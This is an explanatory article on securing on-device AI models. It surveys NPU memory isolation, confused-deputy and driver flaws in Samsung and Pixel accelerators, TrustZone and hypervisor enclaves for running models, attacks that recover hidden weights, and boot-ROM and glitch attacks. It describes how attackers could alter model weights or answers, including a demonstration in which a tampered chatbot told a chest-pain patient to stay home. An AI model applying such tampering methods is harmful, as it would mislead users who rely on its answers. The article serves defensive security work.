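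Suppose the mole app's model is small enough to fit in one page. The SMMU's table for the NPU might look like this:

| Page number the NPU uses | Actual page in memory | Contents | What the NPU may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7,000 | Photograph | Read |
| 21 | 7,350 | Weights | Read |
| 22 | 9,120 | Scores | Read and write |

The SMMU blocks any NPU write to page 21, because the NPU may only read the weights. It also blocks any access to page 23, which isn't in the table. Even an attacker who had taken over the NPU completely couldn't use it to change the stored weights or the kernel, but could still write false scores to page 22.

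This protection depends on which memory the table lets the NPU reach. If the maker saves time by mapping all memory for the NPU, the SMMU blocks nothing. If all apps share one table, a game's command can make the NPU read the patient's photograph. Newer SMMUs can hold a separate table for each app, but the NPU then has to label every memory access with the app it is working for.

The code that manages the IOMMU can have flaws too. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-58941* (2026), published in September, describes an Android flaw in which IOMMU code didn't check its input properly. A program already on the phone might have used it to gain higher privileges without any action by the user. NVD's *CVE-2025-71089* describes a related problem in Linux on x86 computers, where an IOMMU could keep using old table entries after the kernel had reused the memory for something else. The developers fixed this by delaying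 the reuse until the IOMMU had discarded the old entries.

The OS kernel normally fills in the SMMU's tables. The SMMU can protect the kernel from the NPU, but it can't protect a model from someone who already controls the kernel. Some designs therefore have a more privileged layer control the tables.

A component with too much access to memory can be used to alter a model, as a demonstration on servers showed. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security company Eclypsium changed a language model's weights in memory through a data processing unit, a chip that helps to run data centres. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, but it required network access to the chip or to a similar management computer, and certain security settings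 had to be off. Nvidia, which made the computing platform, said that strong memory access protections can block the attack.

The demonstration is direct evidence that weights in memory are a practical target, but it doesn't show that anyone can do the same to a phone, because phones don't contain these data-centre chips.

### Confused deputies

A confused deputy is a privileged program or component that an unprivileged one tricks into misusing its privileges. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder, where it recorded statistics. A user asked the compiler to save output under the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

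An NPU can become a confused deputy if an app gives it a memory address that the app isn't allowed to access. The kernel would stop the app from reading that address directly, but if the NPU reads it for the app and neither the driver nor the SMMU checks whose memory it is, the app bypasses the kernel's restrictions without having to compromise the kernel.

Danduri and Machiry (2026) describe *Speed Kills* as the first in-depth study of this attack on AI accelerators. They examined seven accelerators from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. To find out how each one handled memory, they built DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a language model to help extract the relevant details. It combines static analysis, which examines code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which observes code as it runs. They found the attack was feasible on six of the seven accelerators.

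Danduri, in *Speed Kills*, a talk with the same main title, uses an NPU from NXP to explain how such a weakness can arise. To reduce the number of slow trips through the kernel, the vendor let the app, the kernel and the NPU share memory, and let the app prepare its own commands for the NPU. The NPU had one set of page tables for all programs and no record of which program had sent which command. Danduri points out that even if the designers protected the kernel's memory, one program could still use such an NPU to reach another program's memory.

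An attacker who used the NPU this way could read the mole app's photographs, and could also change the app's model weights if the shared tables let the NPU write to them. The attacker might not need their own malicious app, because a flaw in a legitimate app could let them send commands through it.

Danduri and Machiry report that the problem affects more than 128 SoCs and more than 100 million devices. The SoC figure counts chip designs, each of which can be in many products. The device figure is an estimate of how many devices are exposed, not how many have been attacked. The seven accelerators weren't a random sample, so six out of seven isn't an estimate of the share of all accelerators with the problem.

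The figures are also weak evidence about phones. Qualcomm, Apple, Samsung and MediaTek, which design the chips in most phones, aren't among the seven vendors. Several of the seven, such as Hailo, NXP and Texas Instruments, mainly supply chips for cameras, cars and industrial equipment. Google designs the chips in its Pixel phones, but it also sells AI accelerators for other small devices, so its inclusion doesn't show that the study covered a phone chip. The study is good evidence that a common way of making accelerators fast can break the separation between programs. Whether a given phone has this weakness depends on its driver and on how the maker has set up the SMMU.

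The vendors acknowledged the work, and the problem is listed as CVE-2025-66425 in the public catalogue of security flaws. It may be hard to fix once the chips are on sale, because the design is built around shared memory. Danduri suggests that the driver could check every command before passing it on, though vendors might then have to disclose the closed code that builds the commands. Alternatively, the NPU's firmware could check with the main processor that a command is allowed to use a particular piece of memory.

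*Speed Kills* proposes a defence that checks memory accesses on demand and adds about 15% to the running time. If the NPU took 20 milliseconds to classify a photograph, the check would add 3 milliseconds, too little for a patient to notice. Danduri and Machiry measured the slowdown in a simulator, so it could be different on a real chip.

### Samsung's NPU driver

The evidence about phones is much more direct for Samsung's Exynos chips. In late 2024, Jheng and colleagues at the security company STAR Labs spent a month looking for flaws in these chips and found 13, of which 10 were in the NPU's software.

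They chose the NPU partly because a rule in Samsung's SELinux policy let programs with the label "untrusted_app", which Android gives to ordinary apps, open the NPU device, map its memory and send it requests. The rule didn't include permission to write to the device in the usual way, but apps could send commands without it. Any app that a user installed could therefore reach the NPU driver, which runs inside the kernel.

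Many of the flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. For example, a driver might reserve space for four image buffers and later receive a count of six from an app. If the driver uses the new count without reserving more space, it will read or write memory that belongs to something else. Samsung fixed several of the flaws by making the driver compare the app's count with the real one. In other cases the driver released the same memory twice, and the fix could be as small as clearing one value after the first release.

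Jheng and colleagues were able to read and write any memory on phones including the Galaxy A35, A55 and S24+. They also reported bypassing the hypervisor and running their own code in the kernel. Their goal was to control the phone, not an AI model, but the same access would let an attacker alter a running model.

The problem affected more than one phone. STAR Labs' *(CVE-2025-23095) Samsung Exynos NPU Driver Double Free Leading to Privilege Escalation* describes a flaw in five Exynos chips and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. STAR Labs' *(CVE-2025-23098) Samsung Exynos NPU Driver Use-After-Free in IMB Memory Buffer* describes another flaw in seven chips, going back to the Exynos 980 from 2019. Jheng and colleagues blame fragmented source code management for some of the risk and expect new chips and drivers to bring new flaws.

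They reported the flaws to Samsung in December 2024. Samsung's phone division replied that the flaws didn't qualify for its reward programme, because a separate Samsung company, Samsung DS, makes the Exynos chips. Samsung DS paid a reward for each report and had fixed all 13 flaws by June 2025. Another flaw in the NPU driver became public in March 2026. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-62815* (2026) traces it to a missing check and lists affected chips as recent as the Exynos 2500. This type of mistake usually causes a crash rather than giving an attacker control.

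Google's phones have had a similar problem. *AI Accelerated Exploiting* (2025), the summary of a talk by Jheng and colleagues at the CODE BLUE conference, describes the first known flaw in the Pixel 8's NPU. Google had published no documentation for this NPU, and nobody had publicly analysed it. The researchers still found a way to run code in the kernel on a phone with memory tagging switched on. Google fixed the flaw in 2025.

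### Earlier attacks on phone accelerators

Researchers had been finding such flaws for several years. In November and December 2020, a GitHub Security Lab researcher reported three in the software for Qualcomm's NPU, and the lab published an account of them. Together the flaws let an ordinary app run code in the kernel, and the researcher then switched off SELinux on Samsung phones. Qualcomm's fixes became public in July and October 2021.

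*Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), presented at the Black Hat security conference, describes flaws in the NPU software of Samsung, Apple and Qualcomm. Ordinary apps could reach the Qualcomm driver, and the researchers used it to take full control of a Samsung Galaxy S20 5G. Criminals or spies had already used one of the Samsung flaws in attacks.

Some of the Samsung flaws came from sharing memory between the app, the kernel and the NPU. The kernel's driver checked a number in shared memory, and the NPU's firmware read it again later. An app could change the number in between, and the firmware could then use an unchecked value. Zhang and colleagues found one of these flaws by studying Samsung's fix for an older one. Studying a fix for Apple's NPU software also led them to a new flaw.

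Zhang and colleagues also found that Samsung's phones loaded the NPU firmware without checking a signature. Verified boot may still protect the firmware file in storage, but an attacker who controls the kernel could give the NPU different firmware, which could return false results even if every weight in memory were correct. They examined Exynos chips from several years ago, and Samsung may have added a check since then.

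They mainly advised vendors to improve their SELinux policies. A year later, Jheng and colleagues found that ordinary apps could still open the NPU device on Samsung's phones.

### Who can still get in

Restricting access reduces the number of people who can attack a model, but it can't guarantee that nobody will. If Samsung's policy had kept ordinary apps away from the NPU device, the ten flaws would still have been in the software, but a malicious app couldn't have used them directly. The attacker would first have had to take over a program with permission to use the NPU, which requires another flaw. But app developers would have to send their models through a system service. That service could itself become a confused deputy, because it would handle requests from every app and have more privileges than any of them.

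On an up-to-date phone, someone who can only write an ordinary malicious app will probably fail. They need an unfixed flaw in code that the app can reach, and a way around the kernel's other protections. A spyware company can pay experts to find these. In the Exynos study, three experienced researchers found more than enough flaws in only a month, which suggests that the work can sometimes be quick.

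Older phones are much easier targets. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the security company McAfee found malware in more than 50 apps in Google's official store. The malware identified the phone and downloaded a suitable attack from a collection of 22, including some that exploited flaws in the Linux kernel and in graphics drivers. Android's security updates had fixed all of the exploited flaws by May 2021, so the malware could take over only phones that had missed years of updates.

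Once it had control, it switched off SELinux and replaced system libraries that every app uses. The criminals wanted WhatsApp messages and didn't change any AI models. But the mole app relies on those libraries too, so on such a phone the criminals could have changed the app's answers without touching its model file.

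## Running the model where the main operating system cannot reach it

Verified boot restores an approved kernel at the next restart, but until then an attacker who controls the OS kernel can alter a running model. Some engineers therefore try to put the model where the kernel can't reach it.

To keep the model out of the main operating system's reach, a layer more privileged than the kernel must control access to the memory that holds the weights. Large models also need the NPU, because the main processor is too slow. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a processor alone took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Other apps use the NPU too, so the phone has to switch it safely between the isolated side and the main operating system.

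### TrustZone's two worlds

Arm's TrustZone divides a phone into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small separate operating system and a few trusted applications. Each processor core runs in one world at a time. Software switches worlds with a special instruction that calls the monitor at EL3.

Hardware enforces the division. An address space controller marks up to eight regions of memory as secure and rejects any access to them from the normal world, whatever the kernel's page tables contain. Another controller does the same for the registers through which software operates devices. An attacker with full control of Android's kernel therefore still can't read secure memory, but the secure world can read and write everything in the normal world.

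Phones use the secure world for small jobs such as guarding encryption keys. Makers typically set aside only 10 to 32 MB of memory for it when the phone starts, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues). *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used a development board whose trusted applications shared 14 MB, while AlexNet, an older image classifier, needs 242 MB.

Llama-3-8B needs about 8 GB of memory, and permanently reserving that much on a 16 GB phone would leave other apps short. When Wu and colleagues reserved 8 GB for the secure world on a 16 GB board, the speed of a database in the normal world fell by 43%.

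A large AI program in the secure world is also a risk to the rest of the phone, because secure-world software has so much power. Serious attacks have already exploited flaws in TrustZone systems, as Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues point out in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025). Makers responded by restricting what the secure world can do, which is one reason it has little memory and no access to accelerators.

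### Protected virtual machines

A hypervisor at EL2 can also block the kernel from accessing parts of memory. With one in place, the processor translates every memory address twice. It first uses the kernel's page tables to translate the app's address into an intermediate one, then uses the hypervisor's tables to translate that into the actual location in memory.

Suppose the kernel's page 300 is actual page 7,350 in memory, and a protected virtual machine needs that page for model weights. The hypervisor removes the entry for page 300 from the table it keeps for the main operating system and gives page 7,350 to the virtual machine. The kernel can still write "300" into its own page tables, but the processor finds no actual page for that number and blocks the access.

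Android can run a model in a virtual machine that a hypervisor, the protected Kernel Virtual Machine (pKVM), isolates from the main operating system. The main operating system still manages memory and can take back a page at any time, but the hypervisor wipes the page first. The hypervisor also controls the IOMMU's tables, so an attacker can't use the camera's or the NPU's direct memory access to read the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues count 12,000 lines of code in this hypervisor, a tiny fraction of the number in the Linux kernel.

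A protected virtual machine doesn't need one unbroken stretch of memory, and it can run ordinary Linux, so the chip maker's closed NPU software works inside it without changes. But the secure world can also read the virtual machine's memory. The security of a design based on pKVM therefore depends on the hypervisor and all the privileged software in the secure world.

### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

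Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension for newer processors, removes this dependence by dividing the phone into four worlds. The new realm world runs protected virtual machines, called realms, and the root world contains only the monitor. For every memory access, the hardware checks which world the request comes from:

| Code running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
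|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who finds a flaw in the secure world's key storage still can't reach a model in a realm, and a flaw in the model's software doesn't expose the keys. Within the realm world, a small program called the realm management monitor isolates the realms from each other.

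Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models in a realm, including image classifiers and a chatbot with 1.1 billion weights. The processor carried out at most 22% more instructions than it did running the same models in an ordinary virtual machine. No compatible hardware existed at the time, so they used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but doesn't reproduce delays from caches and memory. They call their figures preliminary. The instruction counts are for the main processor, so they provide little evidence about NPUs.

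### What attestation proves

A developer who sends a model to a phone can't see whether the phone is running the isolated software or an imitation. Attestation solves this with a signed report. Software that the main operating system can't alter hashes the isolated program as it starts, then signs the hash with a key that the main operating system can't use.

In the framework that Abdollahi and colleagues tested, the phone starts a realm from a publicly available image, and the realm opens an encrypted connection to the model's developer. The realm management monitor then provides a signed report that includes a hash of the realm's initial contents and describes the phone's firmware. The developer sends the model only if the signature is valid and the report matches the expected values. This keeps the model from an altered realm, whose hash would differ, and from an imitation, which couldn't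 produce a valid signature.

ASGARD, which Moon and colleagues built on pKVM, also gives the virtual machine a sealing key that stays the same each time the machine starts. The virtual machine encrypts the model with this key before storing it, so the developer has to send the model only once. The virtual machine starts only if the developer has signed its software and the phone's bootloader is locked. An owner who unlocks the bootloader to install another operating system would therefore be unable to use the model.

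An attestation report identifies the software that started, but it doesn't prove that the software has no flaws or that nobody has taken control of it since. In both systems the report goes to the model's developer, and the phone's user has to trust that the protection works.

FlexServe, the design by Wu and colleagues, extends the idea to individual answers. It attaches a signed proof containing hashes of the request and the response, which lets another device check that the answer came from the right model. A clinic could use such proofs to check the mole app's results. However, an attacker who controlled the kernel could replace the photograph with one of healthy skin before the app sent it to the model. FlexServe would then produce a valid proof for the wrong photograph, and the clinic would notice only if it had the original for comparison.

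### One language model's path through TZ-LLM

TZ-LLM runs a whole language model in TrustZone's secure world. Wang and colleagues built it mainly to stop a phone's owner, or a malicious app, from copying the model. They tested it on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with 16 GB of memory and a Rockchip processor.

The paper first calculates the delay in a simple design, where the secure world releases its memory after each request and has to prepare Llama-3-8B again for the next one. Starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, finding 8 GB of contiguous memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights takes 0.9 seconds. Including the time to read the file from storage, the total is 11.6 seconds before the model begins to process the prompt.

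Finding the memory takes so long because TrustZone can protect only a few regions, and each must be contiguous. Other apps' data is usually scattered through such a region, so the kernel has to move it out first.

In TZ-LLM, the model begins as an encrypted file in ordinary storage. The file's key is also encrypted, and only the secure world's operating system can decrypt that key. The main operating system controls the storage, so it reads the file, but it gets only encrypted data.

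When a request arrives, the secure world obtains a block of memory from the main operating system and checks that it directly follows the previous block. The main operating system copies encrypted weights into the block. The secure world then extends TrustZone's protection over the block, so the kernel can no longer reach the weights. It decrypts them and uses checksums, which should reveal whether a hostile kernel forged or altered the data beforehand.

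A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM can start computing with the early layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones. It also prioritises whichever task would otherwise delay the calculation.

For the NPU, Wang and colleagues split the driver. The ordinary Rockchip driver and the parts of Linux it depends on come to about 60,000 lines of code, which they didn't want in the secure world. They left scheduling and power management in the main operating system and put about 1,000 lines, which start the secure jobs and handle their completion, in the secure world. Before each secure job, this small driver takes three steps:

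1. It blocks the main operating system from the NPU's registers and redirects the NPU's signals to the secure world.
2. It waits for any job from the normal world to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the secure memory that holds the job.

The driver must block the registers, then wait for the earlier job to finish, and only then open the secure memory. If it opened the memory before the job had finished, that job could copy the weights out. If it waited for the job before blocking the registers, a hostile kernel could start another one in between.

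The main operating system keeps a single queue for all NPU work, with an empty placeholder for each secure job. When a placeholder reaches the front, the secure driver takes over and checks that the job is genuine, hasn't run already and is next in order. Without these checks, a hostile kernel could corrupt the model's output by making the NPU run one layer twice or skip another.

After the model finishes its answer, TZ-LLM wipes memory and returns it to the main operating system, starting with the memory that held the model's last layers. If enough memory is available, it keeps the early layers loaded so that the next request can start with them while the rest load.

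Wang and colleagues compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected model that the board also loaded from storage for each request. Across four models and three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM lengthened the wait for the first token by 5.2–28.3% and produced later tokens 1.3–4.9% more slowly.

The added wait depends on prompt length. At 128 tokens it was 22.2–55.3%, higher than at 32 or 512 tokens. The system can decrypt weights while it waits for storage if the prompt is short, or while the NPU is busy if the prompt is long. A medium-length prompt leaves less time for this overlap.

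The comparison is less favourable if the unprotected model is already in memory. In that case, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for short conversational prompts, though keeping some layers in memory reduces it. This figure would be more relevant to a phone maker that keeps its assistant's model loaded.

### ASGARD and FlexServe

ASGARD runs the model in a protected virtual machine with direct access to the NPU. The hypervisor lets only one virtual machine use the NPU at a time and resets it before anything else can use it, so that no weights remain. This added about 2,200 lines of code to the hypervisor.

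Most of the software that ASGARD relies on is in the virtual machine, which contains a Linux kernel and Rockchip's closed-source NPU software. Moon and colleagues removed everything the model didn't need and reduced the image to 17.4 MB. A flaw in what remains could still expose the model, and outsiders can't easily review Rockchip's software.

Some of the delay in ASGARD comes from operations that the NPU doesn't support. When the NPU reaches one, it signals the processor, and the signal has to pass through the main operating system before the virtual machine receives it. Moon and colleagues reordered the models' operations so that the unsupported ones ran together. For the part of a small language model that generates text, this reduced the slowdown from 33.88% to 3.26%.

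FlexServe combines a hypervisor with TrustZone. The model's software runs in the secure world, but the hypervisor protects memory page by page, so the kernel doesn't have to clear an unbroken stretch of it. Allocating 8 GB took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44. When nobody is using the model, FlexServe turns the hypervisor's protection off to save time. It turns it back on in about 3 milliseconds, after checking a hash of the hypervisor's code and data.

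| | TZ-LLM | ASGARD | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Secure world | Protected virtual machine | Secure world, with memory that a hypervisor protects |
| Main additions to the trusted computing base | NPU driver of about 1,000 lines, and the program that runs the model | About 2,200 lines in the hypervisor, and a virtual machine of 17.4 MB | Monitor of 4,500 lines, and a program of 8,300 lines that runs the model |
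| Test hardware | Orange Pi 5 Plus (Rockchip RK3588) | Rockchip RK3588S | NanoPC-T6 development board |
| Models | Language models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights | Small image and text models | Language models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights |
| Slowdown compared with no protection | 5.2–28.3% to the first token, then 1.3–4.9% | Up to 6.1% after reordering, and one model ran 1.4% faster | 0.6–6.3% after the first token |

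These slowdowns aren't directly comparable. ASGARD's models finish in a few milliseconds and fit easily in memory, so its results don't show how it would handle an 8 GB model. Wu and colleagues report that FlexServe produces the first token 2.44 times as fast as an improved TrustZone design. They built that design themselves, using some of the same methods as TZ-LLM, and didn't test TZ-LLM itself. In tests without stored layers, FlexServe's advantage nearly disappeared when the board had plenty of free memory.

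None of the three teams reports running its system on a commercial phone. Moon and colleagues examined what moving ASGARD to Google's Pixel 6 would require. Resetting that phone's AI accelerator requires a request to the secure world's operating system, so the hypervisor would need more code and the reset could take longer.

Closed software also hindered the defenders. Wu and colleagues couldn't add their framework's optimisations to the chip maker's NPU runtime, because the runtime runs a model as a sealed unit. They instead used the results of a volunteer project that had reverse-engineered the NPU.

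### Keeping only part of the model inside

Before researchers had a good way to lend the NPU to a TEE, many left it in the normal world and hid the weights from it. ShadowNet, for example, sends multiplications to the accelerator in the normal world because they take up nearly all of a typical image classifier's time (about 99% in MobileNets, a family of small classifiers). It keeps the other operations in the TEE.

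To hide a weight w, ShadowNet multiplies it by a random number λ and adds another random number f:

ŵ = λw + f

In the simple mole classifier, with λ = 2 and f = 5, the accelerator receives 13 instead of the weight 4. For mole A, whose outline has an irregularity of 0.8, it computes 13 × 0.8 = 10.4 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The TEE subtracts the second result from the first and divides by 2, which gives 3.2, the correct value of 4 × 0.8. In a real model, ShadowNet applies the same method to whole filters (groups of weights) and also hides the values that pass between layers.

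ShadowNet has to move data in and out of the TEE repeatedly. On four image classifiers, it increased running time by 61% to 221%, or 48 to 284 milliseconds. A patient would accept that delay for one photograph, but it would be too long for live video. In a test by Moon and colleagues, ASGARD was 4.3 times as fast as their imitation of ShadowNet.

Disguised weights can also reveal information about the original weights. For one common type of layer, ShadowNet only multiplies each filter by a secret number and shuffles the order of the filters. If a filter's weights are (4, 3) and the secret number is 2, the accelerator receives (8, 6), which is longer but points in the same direction.

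Many developers start from a public model and train it a little further, so their weights stay close to the public ones. If the public model has a filter (4.1, 2.9), an attacker can see that (8, 6) points in nearly the same direction and infer that the two match. The attacker then divides (8, 6) by the ratio of their lengths, about 1.99, and gets (4.02, 3.01), which is close to the secret weights.

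ArrowMatch, an attack published in 2025, uses this similarity of direction to recover the hidden weights of language models. Its developers also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which mixes the weights so that their directions change too. The TEE then reverses the effect with a calculation that needs fairly little computing power. ArrowCloak protects against ArrowMatch, but a new kind of attack could still defeat it, just as comparing directions defeated earlier schemes that had seemed safe.

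According to Wang and colleagues, developers using TEESlice instead train the model so that the weights outside the TEE contain nothing private and therefore don't need to be disguised. But the developer has to change the model to fit the method, and part of it remains unprotected. Abdollahi and colleagues conclude from the attacks on split models that the whole model should be inside the TEE. The designs that lend the NPU to the isolated side make this practical for large models.

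### Secrecy without correct answers

Most of this research aims to prevent model theft, as do most of the defences surveyed by Huang and colleagues. A user who fears a wrong diagnosis needs protection against tampering (integrity), which a design can fail to provide even if it keeps every weight secret.

ShadowNet is the clearest case. Suppose an attacker controls the accelerator and returns 0.4 instead of 10.4 for mole A. The TEE subtracts 4 and divides by 2 as usual, and gets −1.8 instead of 3.2. Mole A's score falls from 2.3 to −2.7, so the app reports a suspicious mole as harmless, even though the attacker hasn't learned or changed any weights.

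Sun and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model and suggest adding a check from Slalom, an earlier design. The check works because verifying a matrix multiplication takes far less computation than doing it. If the accelerator returns Y as the product XW, the TEE can choose a random vector r and compare X(Wr) with Yr. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion steps by the ordinary method, and the check takes about 3 million. A wrong Y will probably fail the check, and repeating it with other random vectors makes it very unlikely that a wrong Y will pass.

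Putting the whole model in a TEE or a protected virtual machine protects it much better, since the kernel can't write to the weights or the intermediate results. But Moon and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile main operating system could falsely signal to ASGARD that the NPU has finished. The model would then continue with incomplete results. They discuss this mainly as a possible way to extract weights, but it could also produce a wrong answer. The hypervisor could prevent the attack by checking that each signal is genuine.

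FlexServe aims to provide integrity as well as secrecy, but it borrows the NPU driver from the main operating system and returns it after use. An attacker could alter the driver's code while the kernel has it. Wu and colleagues describe a hash check for their own monitor but none for the driver, so their claim of integrity seems to depend on either adding such a check or assuming that nobody has changed the driver.

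The papers also exclude several kinds of attack. A side channel is a trace such as timing or power use that reveals information indirectly.

| Design | What it aims to protect | Side channels | Physical attack | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Secrecy of the model | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| ASGARD | Secrecy of the model | Excluded | Excluded | Possible, since the main operating system can withhold the NPU's signals |
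| FlexServe | Secrecy and integrity of the model, its inputs and its outputs | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| ShadowNet | Secrecy of the model | Excluded | Not mentioned in the threat model | Not mentioned in the threat model |
| Realm framework of Abdollahi and colleagues | Secrecy of the model and its training data | Excluded | Excluded | Assumed not to happen |

TZ-LLM has side channels through which the main operating system can observe how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes. This information may reveal the model's structure but not its weights, and Wang and colleagues knew of no attack that had stolen a phone language model's weights through a side channel.

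Denial of service is a more serious omission for some uses. The main operating system decides when isolated software runs, so an attacker who controls it can stop the model. If an image filter such as HarmBlock ran in a TEE, a child who had taken over the kernel could bypass the filter by changing Android to display pictures without sending them to it. The designers could prevent this only by also moving control of the screen out of the kernel's reach.

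The same problem affects a model's inputs and answers. Wu and colleagues state that FlexServe can't protect an ordinary app's data from a compromised kernel, which can also make the app skip the check on the signed proof. If the request comes from another program in the secure world, FlexServe protects the input and output. This might suit a face check that unlocks the phone, if the camera also sends its data straight to the secure world. The mole app takes its photograph and displays its result through Android, so a hostile kernel could still mislead the patient.

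### Google's AISeal

Google built AISeal on pKVM. AISeal's protected virtual machine holds personal data such as messages and calendar entries, which an AI assistant needs in one place to answer questions about someone's life. Ang and Jiang, who announced AISeal on 7 October 2026, describe a single vault that several AI services share to save memory and battery power.

The vault can hold a database, a model and an assistant. If a user asks for a summary of the day, the assistant could search the database and run the model inside the vault, then pass only the summary to the main operating system. An attacker who controlled the kernel could read the summary but not the messages used to produce it.

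Ang and Jiang say that AISeal currently uses Google's AppSearch as its database, but running models in the vault still depends on the future link with AICore. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Google wants to protect personal data from a compromised kernel, but much weaker evidence that any phone protects its model this way.

Moving the model into the vault would raise problems that ASGARD addresses, including how to reset the NPU between users. Because several services would share the vault, its internal access rules would also have to keep them apart. A mistake in those rules could let a faulty assistant read data it does not need, even if the hypervisor worked perfectly.

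### Firmware inside the accelerator

An isolated model that uses an accelerator also depends on the accelerator's firmware. MOLE, an attack published in 2025, exploits this in Arm's Mali graphics units, which many phones contain. The main operating system loads firmware onto a small controller inside the graphics unit, and the hardware doesn't check the firmware's signature. An attacker who controls the OS kernel can load altered firmware and wait until a TEE uses the graphics unit. The firmware can then read the protected data or change the results.

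The address space controller and the hypervisor's page tables don't stop MOLE, because they correctly give the graphics unit access to the protected memory. FAARM is a proposed defence in which the monitor at EL3 checks the maker's signature on the firmware, then locks the memory that holds it so that the kernel can't replace the firmware later. Its evaluation used emulation, so it doesn't show how well the defence would work on a real phone.

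NPUs can have the same weakness. Researchers had earlier found Samsung phones that loaded NPU firmware without checking a signature. The Rockchip NPU that Moon and colleagues used has no interface for loading firmware while the phone runs, so an attacker cannot use this method against it. For other NPUs, Moon and colleagues' design requires the hypervisor to reload the genuine firmware at every reset and use it to wipe the NPU's memory. The phone's maker would have to add the wiping function, because only the maker can supply firmware that the phone should accept.

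## Attacks on the boot code, the memory and the chip

Premise 3 is that the hardware works as designed. Every software protection depends on this and on the boot ROM, which nothing else checks, so a mistake in the boot ROM can undermine every later check.

An update can't correct a flaw in boot ROM, because the code is part of the chip's circuit and only a new chip can contain the fix. The programs that run after boot ROM are usually in flash memory, which an update can rewrite. In 2026, researchers disclosed one serious flaw in boot ROM and one in these later programs.

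### A flaw in MediaTek's bootloader

In March 2026 the Donjon, the security team at Ledger, a French company that sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, described an attack on phones with MediaTek chips. *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the team connected a switched-off CMF Phone 1 to a laptop by USB and broke its basic protections within 45 seconds, without starting Android. The attack recovered the phone's PIN, decrypted its storage and extracted secrets from several wallet apps.

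MediaTek's *Product Security Bulletin* (2026) places the flaw in the preloader, the bootloader that the boot ROM starts, and lists 35 affected chips. The preloader is in flash memory, so phone makers can replace it. MediaTek sent them a fix on 5 January, according to Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*. It published the flaw on 2 March, when it knew of no attacks outside the laboratory. A phone stays vulnerable until its maker passes on the fix and the owner installs it. Mitchell gives the flaw's number as CVE-2025-20435, but MediaTek lists it as CVE-2026-20435, so Mitchell's number is probably a mistake.

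Ledger partly blamed TEE software made by another company, Trustonic. Trustonic replied that the same software doesn't have this problem on other companies' chips. Mitchell reports that the flaw could affect any security software that relies on the seed (a starting secret) from MediaTek's boot process. If the boot code leaks that secret, even a TEE with no flaws of its own may fail to keep data confidential.

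The Donjon didn't attack an AI model, so any effect on one is inferred. An attacker who decrypted the storage could copy the models that apps keep there. Altering a model would take another step, and Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) rates the flaw's direct effect on integrity as none. But an attacker with the PIN could unlock the phone and, like the phone's owner, replace the mole app with an altered copy. Verified boot should still reject a changed system image.

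### A flaw in Qualcomm's boot ROM

The other flaw can't be fixed on existing devices. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026), an advisory from the Russian security company's industrial team, lists seven series of Qualcomm chips whose boot ROM lets an attacker bypass the signature checks and run code with the highest privileges. Three, the MSM8909, MSM8916 and MSM8952, are phone processors from the mid-2010s. The other four are modem chips, which also go into cars and industrial equipment. Kaspersky (2026) warns that other Qualcomm chips may have the same flaw.

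The attacker needs a cable and a few minutes with the device, although the advisory rates the attack as highly complex. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) explains that the researchers worked mostly on a modem chip. The public evidence is therefore less detailed for phones. Qualcomm acknowledged the flaw in April 2025 and has promised that future chips won't contain it.

Restarting the phone normally removes an attacker who controls only the OS kernel. The researchers couldn't confirm that code installed through this flaw survives a complete loss of power. However, Sergey Anufrienko of Kaspersky warns that malware can fake a restart, so only cutting the power or fully draining the battery guarantees a clean one. Since most people recharge their phones before the battery is empty, the malware could remain for a long time.

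Nobody has publicly used this flaw to alter an AI model either. In principle, a dishonest repairer could use it to change a model's weights in memory or its answers, probably without erasing the owner's data or triggering the orange warning shown on an unlocked phone. The listed phone processors are too old to run Gemini Nano, but they could run a small classifier like the one in the mole app.

### How a fault changes an answer

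A fault attack makes correct software produce a wrong result by disturbing the hardware. Processors work in short steps, and electrical signals must reach their destination before each step ends. If the supply voltage briefly drops, some signals arrive late, and the processor may store a wrong number or skip an instruction. A strong electromagnetic pulse near the chip can have the same effect. NCC Group's *There's A Hole In Your SoC* (2020) describes applying voltage glitches to a MediaTek boot ROM and notes that affordable tools had made such attacks possible without a large budget.

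A glitch during a signature check may make the phone accept software it should reject. A glitch while the NPU is adding the bias to a mole's score may make the app give a wrong result for that mole and a correct one for the next. The glitch does not change the weights or the stored file, so a hash check would not detect it.

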